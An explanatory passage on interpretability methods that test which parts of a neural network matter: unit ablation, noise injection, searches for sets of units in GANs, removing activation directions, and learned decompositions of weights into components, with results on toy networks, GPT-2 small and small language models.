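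How a network is trained also affects how much class information its units carry. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet that dropped half of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer at random. Its accuracy was 2% lower, and removing any one unit from that layer did much less damage to the worst-hit class. They interpret this as class information spreading across the layer. Units in the layer below became more important to particular classes, which partly compensated for the change. Batch normalisation also made units less class-specific, without changing accuracy much.

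Filter dropout during training makes a later ranking of single filters less informative. Repeating the rotation test on the network trained with dropout might have shown whether it held copies of features in separate filters or represented features as combinations of filters, because removing a direction affects the two differently.

### Adding noise to every unit

Morcos and colleagues defined a single direction as either one unit or a weighted combination of units, and they recognised that ablation only tests the first kind. To check whether networks that memorise shuffled labels are also fragile along other directions, they added increasing amounts of random noise to all units at once, scaling each unit's noise by how much its activation varied over the training images.

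Networks trained on shuffled labels lost training accuracy at lower noise levels than networks trained on true labels, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The greater fragility of the shuffled-label networks therefore doesn't come just from removing whole units.

Noise can't show which directions matter, however. In the two-feature example, independent noise of equal size on h1 and h2 changes the output by the same typical amount as it would if f1 and f2 each had a unit of their own. Because the result doesn't depend on the choice of units, noise is a fair test of a network's overall sensitivity but gives no information about the units. The actual experiment is somewhat less fair because it adds more noise to units that vary more.

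### Searching for a set of units

If several units jointly produce an effect, a researcher can look for the whole set. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, did this in generative adversarial networks, which turn random numbers into realistic images. A separate program labelled the pixels of each generated image as tree, window, person and so on. For a set of units, they measured

effect = (amount of the object with the set forced on) − (amount with the set at zero).

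They usually looked for sets of 20 units in a layer of 512, and there are more than 10^35 such sets. Instead of testing them all, they gave each unit a number α between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. The ablated run multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − α, and the other run moves it the same fraction of the way to a fixed "on" value, k. Gradient descent then finds the α values that minimise

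−effect + λ‖α‖,

where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared α values and λ sets how heavily to penalise intervening on many units. The units with the highest α form the set.

Zeroing a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on the set. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network treats chairs as essential to a conference room. Alternatively, chairs may depend on more units, or on combinations that no set of 20 captures.

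Forcing twenty door units on in the same network added doors to buildings, in a size and style that fitted each building, but not to the sky or trees. Later layers evidently suppressed the signal there, and Bau and colleagues couldn't explain how.

This search can find units that matter mainly as a group, but the researcher has to choose λ, the "on" value, the size of the set and the program that recognises the object. The search also still works unit by unit. In the two-feature example, scaling h1 and h2 removes f1 only if both are set to zero, which also removes f2 for any other part of the network that uses it.

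### Removing a direction

A more direct solution is to remove the combination itself. Let h be the list of activations in a layer, and let d be a list of weights, one per unit, whose squares add up to 1. Removing direction d replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · d) d.

In the two-feature example, h · d equals f1 when d = (1, 1)/√2. Removing this direction lowers the output to 0 for every value of f2. Removing (1, −1)/√2, the direction of f2, doesn't change the output. Both results are correct and hold for every input.

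The researcher has to choose a direction, and even two units have infinitely many. Sparse autoencoders supply one set of candidates. Ahmad and colleagues used singular vectors, which are directions calculated from the weights, alongside single neurons. One could also search for the direction with the largest effect, but Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways showed that this search can find a pathway the network never normally uses.

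Removing a direction also fails to isolate a feature when a layer stores more features than it has units. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) studied a small network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Removing one of them also removes about 10% of the signal along each neighbouring direction and 65% along each of the other two. Some overlap is unavoidable because five directions can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions.

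### Learning components of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by removing parts of the weights instead of parts of the activations. In the pentagon network, each feature has its own column of weights, and deleting one column leaves the other four features unchanged.

In most networks nobody knows the right parts in advance, so their method learns them. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

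W ≈ U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ.

Each component computes one weighted sum of its inputs, with weights V, and adds the result to the layer's output along one direction, U. In the two-feature example, one component could turn f1 into equal contributions to h1 and h2, and a second could turn f2 into opposite contributions. Removing the first component would eliminate the output, and removing the second would not change it.

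To find components like these, the method uses random masks. A small network predicts each component's causal importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 may be fully on, fully off or anything in between. Training adjusts both the components and the predictions so that

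- the components add up to the original weights,
- the masked network gives the same output as the original one, and
- the importance values are as low as possible.

Without the last requirement, the method could set every importance to 1 and learn nothing.

Filter dropout uses the same keep probability for every filter, while this method gives each component its own minimum, which changes with the input. More importantly, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, the method learns the basis for its interventions rather than starting from a given set of units.

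Random masks also let the method detect that at least one of two duplicate components is needed. Suppose two components write the two units of EITHER. The output stays at 1 under every mask only if their importance values add up to at least 1, so they can't both score 0. How they share the importance depends on the penalty, which is the sum of g^p over all components, where g is a component's importance and p is chosen by the researcher. The penalty is lowest with all the importance on one component if p is below 1, and with 0.5 on each if p is above 1.

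In the pentagon network, the method used five of its 20 available components, and these matched the five columns almost perfectly. In a harder test, a network had learned to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, using several for each function. The method found 100 components in the input weights, one per function. No set of single-neuron removals could have separated these functions as cleanly.

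The results still depend on the strength of the penalty on importance. When the penalty was too weak, several components shared one function, and when it was too strong, the method split up a block of output weights that Bushnaq and colleagues believe is a single mechanism. Results for networks that spread the functions over two or three layers also varied with the random starting point. Such errors are much easier to spot in these toy networks, where the researchers knew what to look for, than they would be in a language model.

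### From toy networks to language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the method to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found components in the first two-layer block that were active only on one athlete's name. Removing the corresponding directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and had little effect on its prediction for the other athlete. For Bryant, the largest drop required removing one direction for "Kobe" and one for "Bryant".

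They also warn that, with so few examples, the decomposed model can develop new computation in components the examples don't need, and this computation would explain nothing about the original model. To counter this, they replace only a random subset of layers at a time, so that the new components must work alongside the original weights.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 10,000 components remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. Components in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so even a perfect ranking of heads would not have isolated them.

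Their main change was to add masks chosen to do as much damage as possible, because random masks can easily miss a harmful combination. Any combination of supposedly unimportant components should be safe to remove, not just the full set, which matters when components cancel each other out. Suppose a decomposition of the two-feature network used separate components for the f2 part of h1 and the f2 part of h2. With f1 at 1 and f2 at 3, removing both would leave the output at 1, but removing only the first would lower it to −0.5. The stricter rule counts both as important, which favors merging them into one component that the method can safely remove.

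The decomposition only partly passes this test. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging mask and 40.2 after 320 steps, so masking some combinations of "unimportant" components still destroys the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can exploit random interference from parts that normally do almost nothing. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough. Even with ordinary random masks, the decomposed model predicted text only as well as the original had after 27% of its training.

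They also argue that working with weights avoids having to choose a replacement value for activations. This seems only partly right, because switching off a component has the same effect as setting its weighted sum, V · x, to zero. The method therefore still uses a replacement value, which is always zero.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which is right. They tie each component to a feature of the model's activations, which switches the component on or off. They train the components to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix rather than that of the whole model, which makes the method practical for larger models.

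They compared their method with the 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues on one weight matrix from each of three models. In one test, a language model had to pick out the example that didn't belong among five, four of which activated the same component. In the other, they removed the components with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature and measured how specifically that feature changed, compared with removing random components:

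| Model | Odd one out, Cao and colleagues | Odd one out, Bushnaq and colleagues | Specificity against random, Cao and colleagues | Specificity against random, Bushnaq and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 3.1 times | 0.9 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% | 2.7 times | 0.5 times |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% | 6.7 times | 0.9 times |

Random guessing would score 20% on the first test, so the older method's components were close to meaningless in the two larger models. The second test measures changes in features at the output of the same weight matrix, so the test suits a method trained to reproduce that output.

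Cao and colleagues also left out the requirement that the final output survive random removals, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. This may make their components easier to interpret, but the output no longer necessarily needs every active component. In the two-feature network, their method would have to keep the f2 component on to reproduce h1 and h2, although the output ignores f2. To find out whether the output depends on a component, one still has to remove it and measure the change.
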